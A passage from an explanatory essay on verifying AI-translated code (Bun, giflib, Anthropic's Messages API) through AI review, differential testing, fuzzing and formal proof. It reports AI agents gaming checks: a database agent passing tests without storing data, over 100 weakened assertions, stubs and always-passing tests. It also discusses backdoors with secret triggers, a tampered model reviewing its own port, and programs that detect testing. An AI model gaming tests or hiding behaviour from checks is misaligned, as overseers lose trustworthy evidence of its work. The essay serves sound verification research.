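Sumner guarded against this by keeping the author's explanation from the reviewer. Each reviewing agent worked in its own context (the text a model can draw on). In the example he published, that context held the changed lines but not the Zig file or the plan. His reason for separating author and reviewer is the same one that applies to people, who tend to want their own work accepted. A reviewer without the author's reasoning has to work out independently what the code does.

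The Windows connection-closing bug shows how this can work. The reviewer needed to know about the C library's delay, which is general knowledge about a widely used library, and to notice from the few changed lines where Rust would free the memory. The fix was a single call that stopped Rust from freeing the memory and left that to the library.

But the assertion that broke hot reloading was also a single visible line, and putting necessary code inside `debug_assert!` is a known mistake in Rust. Two reviewing agents were supposed to check every change, and the mistake still reached users of the early builds. One success and one failure don't establish a rate, so researchers use collections of known faults to measure it.

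Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such faults from 98 open-source projects. For each fault that a person had confirmed and fixed, they gave an AI reviewer the change that introduced it, without saying that the change contained a fault. The reviewer succeeded if one of its five most serious comments identified the fault. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, ran a similar test on somewhat older models, using 174 faults from Python projects.

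| AI reviewer | Faults in the test | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Code Assist | 174 from Python projects | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, revising its own review | the same 174 | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000 in five languages | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | the same 1,000 | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | those that people caught before the merge | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | those that people found only after the merge | 64.2% |

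The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but in the larger one, new models released over five months cut the share of faults missed from about half to just over a quarter. In the last two rows, which are the most relevant to replacing people, the best AI reviewer missed a fifth of the faults that human reviewers had caught but found almost two thirds of those they had missed. On this evidence, a team that uses both human and AI reviewers will find more faults than a team that uses only one.

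These results probably overstate how well the AI reviewers perform, because the projects are public and the models may have seen the later repairs during training. On 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, though Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to faults that a reviewer can't recognise without knowing more of the project. Agents also did worse on large changes and on faults that depend on distant parts of the code. Half of the open-source changes had fewer than 190 lines, so a million-line port is far outside what the test measured, even if agents review it in pieces.

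The researchers also saw agents accept misleading descriptions and comments, much as people did in Wen's experiment. The agents mostly read the code instead of running it. Even Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps, although running the program is often the quickest way to settle a doubt.

### False alarms and false praise

AI reviewers also make comments that aren't useful. Pereira and colleagues had other models judge each comment, and they rated about 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, even though it found so few of the known faults. GPT-5-mini found as many faults as GPT-5.2, but its share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower. Usefulness is partly subjective, and the three experts who checked a sample of the judgements often disagreed with each other. In a process like Bun's, people don't have to read the useless comments, but another agent may act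 on one and change correct code.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell agents how to work on a project. Claude and another tool, OpenCode, found fewer than 4% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. In one case, a human reviewer had objected that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist, and OpenCode praised the same file for its correct folder structure. Bun's porting guide was also an instruction file, so Sumner's reading of it may have been a more valuable check than the agents' search for mistakes.

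*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests why AI reviewers miss some faults. It tested them on several short functions, each with one planted fault. Some faults were textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early, while others were wrong only by the customs of a particular trade, such as an aircraft maintenance rule that required two limits to be reached when either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how much knowledge of the trade the fault required. In a translation, the old program contains the correct rule, but a reviewer can use it only if it sees the old code as well as the new.

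### Whether reviewers miss the same things

A second reviewer helps most if the two miss different faults. Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1% of the faults in the larger test. If a second reviewer independently missed the same share, both would miss about 8% of the faults (0.281 × 0.281). If the second reviewer missed exactly the same faults as the first, the two together would still miss 28.1%.

Engineers once hoped to get this kind of independence by having separate teams write the same program, so that a system could run all the versions and follow the majority. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile-defence system from the same specification. The researchers then ran every version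 on one million inputs.

Each version was reliable by itself, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, this should have happened on about 126. The programmers had not copied from each other. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people went wrong in the same places, sometimes through different mistakes. The experiment covers only one small program written by students, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to other software, but it shows that separate authors are not enough to make failures independent.

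Copies of one model differ much less than those students did, because they share their training. A fresh context removes only the influence of the author's reasoning. Yang and colleagues offer indirect evidence of this. Setups with several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, whereas one extra reviewer with independent misses should have added about 20 percentage points to the best result. The comparison is loose because several agents may divide a review instead of repeating it, and only five comments counted. Telling one agent to explore more improved the result by 5.8% and cost 10% more.

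Using a model from another company to review the code should help, but perhaps less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one large collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing code, but these results are a reason to doubt that approvals from three models are worth three times as much as one.

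The faults caught before and after merging suggest that people and AI reviewers miss different things, which is partly why human review is valuable. However, Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones. They also saved no time, because the AI's comments drew their attention to the places it had already looked at. Reviewers might contribute more if they read the code before seeing the AI's comments.

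### What finding faults leaves undone

The benchmarks measure only how well a reviewer finds ordinary mistakes from the history of real projects, so they can't show whether an AI reviewer would have become suspicious of Jia Tan. An AI could compare every packaged release with its public repository, which volunteers rarely have time to do, and that would have exposed the extra script in XZ Utils. But if an attacker had tampered with the model that writes a port, a copy of that model would be a poor choice to review the port, because it could be compromised in the same way.

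AI review also spreads little knowledge among people. When a reviewing agent reported the fault with the closing connection, another agent could repair it without anyone on Bun's team learning how the library closes connections. The reviewer's finding is in the record of changes, but someone on the team would have to look it up.

Responsibility is easier to keep, at least formally. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), projects with rules on AI-written contributions generally allow them but require disclosure and an accountable person. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without a written comment, both before and after the change to AI, but the typical reviewer came to give about twice as many of these silent approvals. A silent approval records who accepted the code but doesn't show whether that person read it.

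## Testing the new program against the old one

Reviewers, human or AI, mostly try to predict what a program will do by reading its code, while testers run it. A tester can notice that Bun's Rust version prints "oxfmtr" where the Zig version printed "oxfmt" without reading any of the Rust.

To test new software, the tester has to know the right output for each input. Someone who writes an image decoder from scratch can give it a photograph, but must then work out what colour every pixel should be, or look at the screen and hope to spot mistakes. Testers call a source of right answers an oracle. Someone translating an old decoder already has an oracle, because the old decoder can process the same photograph and a computer can compare the two results pixel by pixel. Testing with ten million photographs instead of ten therefore takes more computer time but hardly any more human work.

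Testing the new program against the old one is called differential testing. The tester runs both programs on the same input and looks more closely at that input if the outputs differ. A difference doesn't show which program is wrong, so somebody still has to decide. If both programs make the same mistake, the comparison finds nothing, but users of a port already had that mistake in the old program.

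If a program puts the current time or a random number in its output, even two runs of the old version will differ. The tester has to remove such parts before comparing the outputs, for example by replacing every time of day with the same word. Anything removed this way is no longer tested. A tester who ignores all times will not notice if the new program reports them in the wrong time zone.

The choice of inputs matters at least as much as the comparison:

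| Method | Source of the inputs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | cases that people or agents wrote down | cases nobody thought of |
| Fuzzing | a program that generates unusual inputs | faults that need one exact value or a long series of steps |
| Copied live traffic | real users | whatever users did not do during the comparison |

### Test suites, written by people or agents

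An experiment at Intel shows what can happen without tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had a model translate a command-line program for Git, about 112,000 lines of C, and deliberately left the program's test suite out of the process. The model produced about 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code, all of which compiled. The help command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

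One cause was that the translation compared the memory addresses of two pieces of data when it should have compared their contents. Two identical copies have different addresses, so the result was always "not equal". Rust permits both comparisons, and both are memory-safe. The model had also left some file-handling functions as empty stubs.

A developer working with an agent repaired the program in eight hours, with only about $6.50 of model use. Afterwards, `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository, and the program completed a benchmark script without crashing. Not crashing is a much weaker result than giving the right output, and the researchers report an exact match only for `git blame`.

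Tests help more if the translator can use them while it works. On 80 small C projects from DARPA's TRACTOR programme, GPT-5.4 produced 63 translations that passed every test when it worked without feedback, and 70 when it could see which tests failed and try again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 73 to 75.

Many owners of old software have no tests, so Arvinte and Cornelius asked another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to write them for 68 C libraries from the same collection, treating the C code's behavior as correct. Branch coverage, the share of the possible paths at the code's decision points that the tests take, averaged 88%, and the average cost was $13 per library. Translations guided by these tests were as good as those guided by tests that experts had written. The projects had at most 3,000 lines each, so this doesn't show what would happen with a bank's main accounting system, but it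 makes the lack of a test suite a much smaller obstacle.

Branch coverage records whether a test ran some code, but not whether the test would have detected a wrong result. Bun's mistake with damaged UTF-16 files appeared only when the number of bytes was odd, so a test with an even number could have run every line involved without revealing the mistake. Arvinte and Cornelius also warn that a model may write tests that always pass, especially when it writes them together with the code.

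An agent can also pass a sound test in the wrong way. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests even though it no longer stored data. The values in the tests followed a pattern, so the program could calculate each value when a test requested it. The trick would have failed on the first request if the testers had stored random values in both the old and new databases and then read them back.

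### Fuzzing

A fuzzer is a program that automatically feeds unpredictable inputs to another program. To test an image decoder, it might take a valid picture, change a few bytes and run the decoder on the result, repeating this many times a second. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the decoder's code ran on each picture. They keep any picture that caused new code to run and change it further, which helps them reach code deeper in the program.

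An ordinary fuzzer can't check whether a program's output is correct, so it can report little except crashes and memory errors. Differential fuzzing runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and reports any difference in their results. This suits translation well, since a port can go wrong in many ways that don't make it crash.

Random bytes work for testing programs that read images or network messages, but a compiler would reject nearly all of them at the first step. *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) describes structure-aware fuzzing, in which the fuzzer generates valid source code instead. The compiler for Gleam, a programming language, can produce either Erlang or JavaScript. A Gleam program should behave the same in both, so each version can be used to check the other. The developer had first used a language model to generate unusual programs, which cost about $20 and uncovered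 one bug.

Language models have since become much better at finding faults by reading code, but fuzzing still finds some that they miss. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google regularly uses on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. In six months, the AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. That method tends to underestimate overlap, which was about 60% in separate experiments. By either figure, each tool found many vulnerabilities that the other didn't. A team therefore has reason to both fuzz its port and have people or agents review it.

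### Google's replacement of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a port of giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, in which differential fuzzing was central. Image decoders are a common target for attackers because they process files from strangers and often contain memory errors.

*谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) describes how the engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils gave Gemini about 3,000 lines of C and asked for a Rust version that other programs could use in the same way. The first version needed human corrections, mostly where Rust and C exchange data and the compiler cannot determine which language's code owns the memory. The engineers then had the old and new libraries decode more than 30 million real GIF files and required the pictures to match bit for bit. A fuzzer also ran 200 million trials over six days.

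The fuzzer found two bugs in the old C code. One was an edge case that the decompression code handled wrongly. The other, more serious, was an out-of-bounds write that an earlier fix to giflib had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the same flaw, now registered as CVE-2026-26740. By then Google was using the Rust version, which didn't have it.

Differential testing can also teach people about the old program. Giflib had been in use for decades, and its users learned of the flaw after somebody looked for differences. Reproducing such flaws in the port would have been a mistake, so the engineers had to make exceptions to their standard of a perfect match.

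Google also removed the sandboxes around its image decoding, which made the slowest requests faster. A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the system. Removing it is reasonable for safe Rust, but the compiler's safety guarantee doesn't cover the code that exchanges data with C. A sandbox would have contained a mistake there too, so Google now relies on its engineers having got that code right. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need ongoing human oversight.

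Giflib is close to an ideal case for this kind of testing, because a decoder turns one file into one picture and Google had tens of millions of real files to try. Bun is nearly 180 times as large, and it also opens network connections, starts other programs and changes files, all of which are harder to compare.

### Copied live traffic and the Messages API

An online service has an even better supply of inputs in the requests its users are currently sending. The old version answers them as usual. The service also sends a copy of each request to the new version and logs its answer for comparison. Users never see that answer, so they aren't harmed if it is wrong. GitHub released Scientist, a software library for such comparisons, in 2016. The method is simplest for requests that only look something up. If a request makes a payment, the testers must stop the new version from paying a second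 time.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a large project of this kind. An API is an interface through which one program uses another, and the Messages API is the main way customers' programs and Anthropic's own Claude Code reach the company's models. Its traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. The API was written in Python, and Rust would need much less processor time per request.

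Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week, but checking it took months. Anthropic contrasts this with a sudoku, which is slow to solve but quick to check. With a live service, checking takes longer than writing because customers come to depend on quirks that no test covers and no document defines as correct.

At one stage, the tests alone would have made the Rust version look nearly finished. It passed about 98% of them, but when Anthropic compared it with the Python version on inputs from production, only about a quarter of the results matched.

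A single error, such as leaving out an item that appears in most replies, could make most comparisons fail, so the second figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the code was wrong. But whatever the differences were, they affected ordinary requests from real customers, and the tests had hardly detected them.

Anthropic also found more than 100 weakened assertions. An assertion that originally required an exact error message, for example, might now accept any error. The test becomes easier to pass, so the pass rate rises without any improvement in the program. As with the stubs in Bun's port, the number people were watching improved, and someone had to check why.

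A language model rarely gives the same reply twice, so if each version had sent the request to the model separately, the replies would have differed even with identical code. Anthropic instead replayed the same model reply to both versions, so that any remaining difference came from the API's own code. Teams of Claude agents then traced the differences to their causes and fixed them.

Engineers still judged the fixes, and in one case they rejected a shortcut that had passed the local checks. A comparison shows whether a difference has gone away, but someone has to understand the change to tell whether the agent repaired it properly or in a way that will cause trouble later. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) likewise attributes the months of delay to both testing and human review. It puts the saving at about 70% of the processor time per request, so the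 same processors can handle roughly three times as many requests.

Anthropic owns both Bun and the Messages API, but Bun's team merged its port after 11 days. Bun's users had to wait another three months for a stable release, so the contrast between the two projects is smaller than it looks. Still, a mistake in the Messages API would have affected every paying customer at once, and Anthropic did not use a test suite to decide when the new program was ready.

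### Kelley's objection to Bun's tests

Kelley, the creator of Zig, thinks the case for merging Bun's port contradicts itself. Sumner justified the rewrite by pointing to the many bugs in the Zig version, all of which had got past Bun's test suite. Kelley asks why the same suite should then be good enough for "1 million lines of unreviewed slop".

Kelley also disputes Sumner's implication that Bun's team had been fuzzing the Zig code. He recalls the team telling him in calls that it was not fuzzing anything. The two statements may refer to different periods, and relations between Kelley and Bun had broken down by the time he wrote. But if Kelley is right, the old program had been tested less than Sumner's readers would assume.

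"Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, because two agents were supposed to review every change and Sumner read part of the code, but the contradiction still needs an answer. The usual answer is that a port only has to behave the same as the original. The tests therefore have to find every change in Bun's behaviour, but not every bug, since a bug carried over from the Zig to the Rust leaves users no worse off. Also, many of the old bugs were memory errors, which the compiler now rejects in safe code, so the tests have less to catch.

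This answer makes the task easier, but it doesn't show that Bun's test suite can do it. A suite compares the two versions only on the cases it contains. If it lacks the inputs that triggered the old bugs, it may also lack the inputs on which the Rust version behaves differently. Bun's 19 known regressions are differences of this sort. The Messages API is a stronger example, because its tests and the comparison with production gave such different results for the same program. The answer is convincing if the team runs both versions on a wide range of inputs, as Google did with giflib.

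Kelley's inference has a weakness too. The bugs that remain in a released program are always the ones its tests missed, because the developers fixed the others before anyone else saw them. Even an excellent suite would leave some, so their existence says little about how good the suite is. Suppose it catches 95% of all mistakes:

| | Mistakes made | Caught by the tests | Left for users |
|---|---|---|---|
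| Several years of work by hand | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| A port by agents in 11 days | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |

The figures are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how many mistakes the agents made as well as on how good the test suite is. The suite catches the same share of faults in both rows, yet users of the port get five times as many faults, all at once. A team can estimate that share for its own suite by putting known faults into a copy of the program and counting how many the tests catch. The number of mistakes the agents made is harder to find out. With only 19 known regressions by July, Bun has done far better than the second row, unless most of its faults have not been found yet.

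### How much a clean result proves

Even if a comparison finds no differences, the new program may still fail on some small share of inputs, p, that the tester happened to miss. If the tester picks an input at random, the chance that it passes is 1 − p. The chance that n inputs picked this way all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a large p, a clean result would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, and the borderline value follows in a few steps:

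- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n

Here ln is the natural logarithm. After n random inputs without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, this gives:

| Clean comparisons | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day that this still allows |
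|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If the old and new programs give the same results on a million requests, the new one may well have no failures, but the test can't rule out 3,000 a day.

Three days of copied traffic from such a service would supply three billion comparisons, enough to reach the last row. Operators of busy services can therefore learn a great deal about how a port handles everyday requests without anyone reading its code. A program that runs 200 times a day would take almost 14 years to reach even the second row.

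These figures depend on conditions that real tests rarely meet in full. The inputs have to be typical of what the program will receive later, and traffic copied in November contains no requests made on 29 February. The inputs also have to be independent. If a million requests come from 1,000 customers whose programs keep sending much the same request, the test is closer to 1,000 trials than to a million, and 3 in 1,000 of the customers could still have a problem. The program also has to stay the same, so strictly speaking the count restarts after each repair. Finally, the comparison has to detect any failures that occur.

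Google's 30 million real GIF files come fairly close to a typical sample. The 200 million fuzzing trials can't go into the same formula, because a fuzzer is designed to produce files that hardly any user would send. The trials are valuable for finding faults but are little help in estimating how often users will encounter one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the limits of this approach for systems whose failure could kill people. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show that a system meets this target, by the same formula, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 34 years, and a single repair would mean starting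 again.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. Statistical models can extrapolate from the faults that developers have already found and fixed, but they too need impractically long tests to reach such low rates. Running several versions of the program together would help only if engineers could show that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment had made doubtful. These limits don't undermine testing for Bun or the Messages API, where an occasional failure is tolerable and trials are plentiful. But a team that translated flight-control software could not use its tests to justify leaving the result unread.

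### Rare triggers and hidden behaviour

The bound applies to random inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose an image decoder contains a backdoor that opens when a file includes a particular eight-byte sequence. There are about 18 billion billion possible sequences, and a fuzzer working blindly at the speed of Google's would need around 1.5 billion years to try them all. A million clean comparisons would correctly show that random files almost never open the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the sequence can open it every time.

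A fuzzer that records which code it reaches can find a secret eight-byte sequence much faster than random guessing if the program checks the bytes one after another. Each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and needs only about 256 tries for the next byte. In the best case, it finds all eight after some 2,000 tries. An attacker can prevent this by having the program scramble the whole sequence and compare only the result, so that the fuzzer can't detect when some of the bytes are correct. The backdoor in XZ Utils responded only to the holder of a secret key, and no realistic amount of random testing would have triggered it.

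Hidden behaviour can also depend on whether a program is being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner until they ended. A program that receives copied traffic might similarly detect a test from signs such as old dates in the requests. Nothing suggests that Claude or Gemini put such code into these ports. Even if they had, comparisons would still provide good evidence about accidental mistakes.

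Accidental faults can be just as rare. Bun's mistaken limit on long file names had no effect on projects below it, so the old and new programs would have matched on any number of small projects. Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, says differential fuzzing provides "empirical confidence". Reading the code offers a different chance to find a problem, because someone who saw an image decoder scrambling part of a file and comparing it with a fixed value could at least ask what that was for.

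## Proving a program correct instead of reading it

Tests show how a program behaves only on the inputs someone tried, so even a billion tests can miss a backdoor triggered by one secret sequence of bytes. A proof can cover every input. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do, not how. Until recently, experts had to write such proofs by hand, and few software owners could afford them. AI agents now write proofs that are millions of lines long.

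### A sorting function and its proof

Suppose a program needs a function that sorts a list of numbers. The specification has two conditions:

- no number in the output is smaller than the one before it;
- the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as often as before.

A simple way to write the function is to take off the first number, sort the rest, and put the first number back where it belongs:

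```
sort(empty list)  = empty list
sort(first, rest) = insert(first, sort(rest))
```

Here `insert` puts a number directly before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Given 3, 1, 2, the function sorts 1, 2 by the same method and then inserts the 3 at the end. The proof has three steps:

1. An empty list comes out empty, which meets both conditions.
2. Suppose the function correctly sorts every list of a certain length. Given a list with one more number, it sorts the rest correctly and then inserts the number it took off. Everything before that number is smaller and nothing after it is, so the output is in order. No number has disappeared or appeared twice.
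3. The function is therefore correct for lists of length 0, hence for length 1, hence for length 2, and so on without end.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, someone writes the specification, the function and the proof in a formal language. A checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the checker should be no more than a few thousand lines long so that people can audit all of it. Programmers have also written several independent checkers for Lean, and a disagreement between two of them exposes a fault in one, according to a presentation by the nonprofit that develops the language (Lean, 2026).

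An AI reviewer's approval is only as reliable as its judgement. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof with an error, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

The person responsible now reads the two conditions and can skip the function. If an agent replaced the function with a faster one 500 lines long and proved that correct too, the same two conditions would still describe the output. This is a serious answer to the claim that no other check supplies the knowledge people used to get from reading code, because the specification is a better source than the code for learning what this function returns.

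### Proved and still wrong

The specification has to be right, though. Without the second condition, a function that always returned an empty list would pass, since an empty list is in order.

Even both conditions together may not be enough. Suppose a bank uses the function to sort payments by date. A customer with £20 receives £100 in the morning and spends £80 in the afternoon. Both payments have the same date, so the specification allows them in either order. If the £80 comes first, the account appears to be £60 overdrawn and the bank charges a fee. This problem can't arise with plain numbers, because equal numbers are interchangeable. The old C program may always have kept payments from the same day in their original order, even though nobody had asked for that. A translation that doesn't keep that order could still be proved to meet the specification, and the bank would charge the customer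 the fee.

De Moura's main example has a similar gap. Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with very little human guidance, and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. It would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, or if they used a private format no other program could read. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which makes both unlikely. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude has since proved that the Linux kernel's zlib follows the published standard for the format.

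If agents also write the specifications, people have to look for such gaps in text they did not write. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark of verified programming. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects less encouraging results. In one, researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model formalized the claim with x as a whole number. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal to 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim can be proved.

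In another case, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data consistent across several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of Etcd's method for doing this. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The formal models that leading AI systems wrote in that study scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

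### The proof that comes with Rust

The Rust compiler proves some properties of a program without the programmer having to write a proof. By checking types, ownership and borrowing, it establishes that code without unsafe blocks never uses freed memory and never lets two simultaneous tasks change the same data without coordination, whatever the input.

The specification that Rust's compiler checks is the same for every program, so nobody has to write a new one, but it can't cover what a particular program is for. A function that wrongly returns an empty list still compiles. A program in safe Rust can also stop unexpectedly, run forever or fill memory with data it no longer needs.

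Ralf Jung and colleagues proved in *RustBelt* (2018) that the rules give this protection in a simplified version of Rust, provided that the unsafe code in libraries behaves correctly. The real compiler is far larger than their model, and programmers have found contrived safe programs that it wrongly accepted. The unsafe code is a bigger problem in practice. Lean attributes about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software to it. Google engineers are building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers write a formal statement of what unsafe code must guarantee, in a comment beside the code, so that they or an agent can prove it. A port like Bun, with 13,000 uses of "unsafe", could benefit a great deal, since few people will read them all.

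Proofs about type checkers have also become faster to write. With Claude's help, Ilya Sergey, a researcher in Singapore, took 27 working days to prove the correctness of the borrow checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. The proof has 39,000 lines and would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but a person still had to come up with new proof strategies.

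### Proving that a translation is faithful

Translators can often avoid writing a specification, because they can use the old program as one. They then have to prove that the new program does only what the old one could have done. Computer scientists call this refinement and write it as

Behaviours(new) ⊆ Behaviours(old)

The relation runs in one direction because C sometimes permits more than one result, and the Rust program may always give the same one. Where the C program has undefined behaviour, any result counts as permitted, so a translation of Wallach's password check could satisfy the relation and still let the stranger in. To rule that out, the owner would also need to prove, for example, that only the right password produces a welcome in the new program.

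One could prove a translator correct once, as CompCert's developers did for a C compiler, and then trust all its output. Kim, Ryu and Hong write in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) that nobody has done this for any C-to-Rust translator, and that a language model has no fixed procedure to prove correct. The alternative is to prove that a particular pair of programs is equivalent. When a tool attempts this for each translation it receives, the method is called translation validation. De Moura suggests using equivalence proofs for new software too, with a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one.

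Kim and colleagues built a tool of this kind, R2C2. Its main difficulty is that C and Rust store the same data differently. A C function that sorts a list receives the address of the first number and the address just past the last, while the Rust function receives an address and a length. R2C2 compiles both programs into LLVM IR, a language that C and Rust compilers produce before machine code. One agent then matches the inputs of the two functions and records, for example, that both represent a list. For library functions, the tool relies on short specifications, and the one for sorting has the same two conditions as above.

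A second agent writes the proof in Rocq. It starts both programs with the same list and shows that the lists still match after each operation. For a loop, it has to find a statement that is true at the start of every round. If both programs compare the same two neighbouring numbers in a round, and then either both stop or both move on to the next pair, they agree however many times the loop runs. If the agent concludes that no proof exists, it must propose an input on which the programs differ, and R2C2 runs both programs on that input to check.

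The researchers had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs, with an average length of 13 lines, and got these results:

| Outcome | Translations |
|---|---|
| The agent proved the translation faithful | 486 |
| The agent found a real difference | 3 |
| The agent reported a difference that came from undefined behaviour in the C | 23 |
| The tool could not handle the program | 7 |

A typical proof took 13 minutes and cost $1.09. A few hard cases raised the average to 23 minutes and $2.91. People chose the permitted inputs for each program, such as non-empty lists, and examined the 26 reported differences.

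A proof can find differences between the original program and its translation that tests almost certainly won't. In one real case, a C program stored the length of a text in a 32-bit integer. For a text of 4,294,967,299 characters, the stored length wrapped around to 3, and the program copied three characters and carried on. The Rust version made the same mistake with the length but then went through the whole text, so it ran past the end of its list and halted. Two older checking tools, which explore only a limited range of inputs, missed this difference. Halting is arguably better than ignoring four billion characters, so somebody still has to decide whether the "error" needs fixing.

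The researchers also proved correct the translation of a 312-line image compression library, which took almost 20 hours of agent time. At the same rate per line, Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig would take about 34,000 hours, or only some three weeks for 64 agents, but large programs are probably harder per line than small ones. R2C2 also translates only from C, and it failed on some common features, such as recursive data structures. Its users must also trust the researchers' model of LLVM IR and their specifications of Rust's library functions.

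Other teams are working on larger or more specialised programs. *Heimdall* (2026) translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel and accepts a translation only if a formal check shows that it is equivalent to the original. Two other projects belong to DARPA's TRACTOR programme. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a translator, CRISP, that rewrites C in small steps using both rules and language models, and a checker, CLEAR, for programs that do several things at once. Galois gives no results and calls CLEAR both a testing tool and a formal verifier, so it is hard to know how much it will prove. The second project, ForCLift, received $5 million. One of its leaders, Alvin Cheung, said in Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) that extending their method to C and Rust was "still a complex and unsolved problem". R2C2 avoids that problem by having a language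 model translate the code and then trying to prove the result faithful.

### Proving chosen properties

Owners who don't need full equivalence can limit the proof to the properties they care about most. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. OpenNET reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Anthropic generated the specifications from the libraries' existing fuzzing tests, so nobody had to write them from scratch. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzzers had missed.

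Freedom from memory errors doesn't guarantee correct output, since an image decoder that turned every photograph black could still have it. But it is most of what owners hope to gain by leaving C. If agents can prove an old C library free of memory errors, its owner can keep the C code and the people who know it. The proof covers only the chosen entry points, though, and may need repair whenever the code changes, whereas Rust's compiler repeats its check at every build.

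Google DeepMind chose stronger properties to prove for Signal, an encrypted messaging service whose core library is in Rust. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how agents verified the library's main cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messages, not the whole library. Human experts decided what to prove, and *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that people had to check only about 1% of the codebase. When the team put two old bugs back, the system proved that version unsafe. This is a good test of a specification because a specification that was too weak would have allowed the bugs.

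| Program | What the proof establishes | Who wrote it | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, the core of an operating system, 8,700 lines of C | the code does exactly what its specification requires | experts, in 20 person-years | everything |
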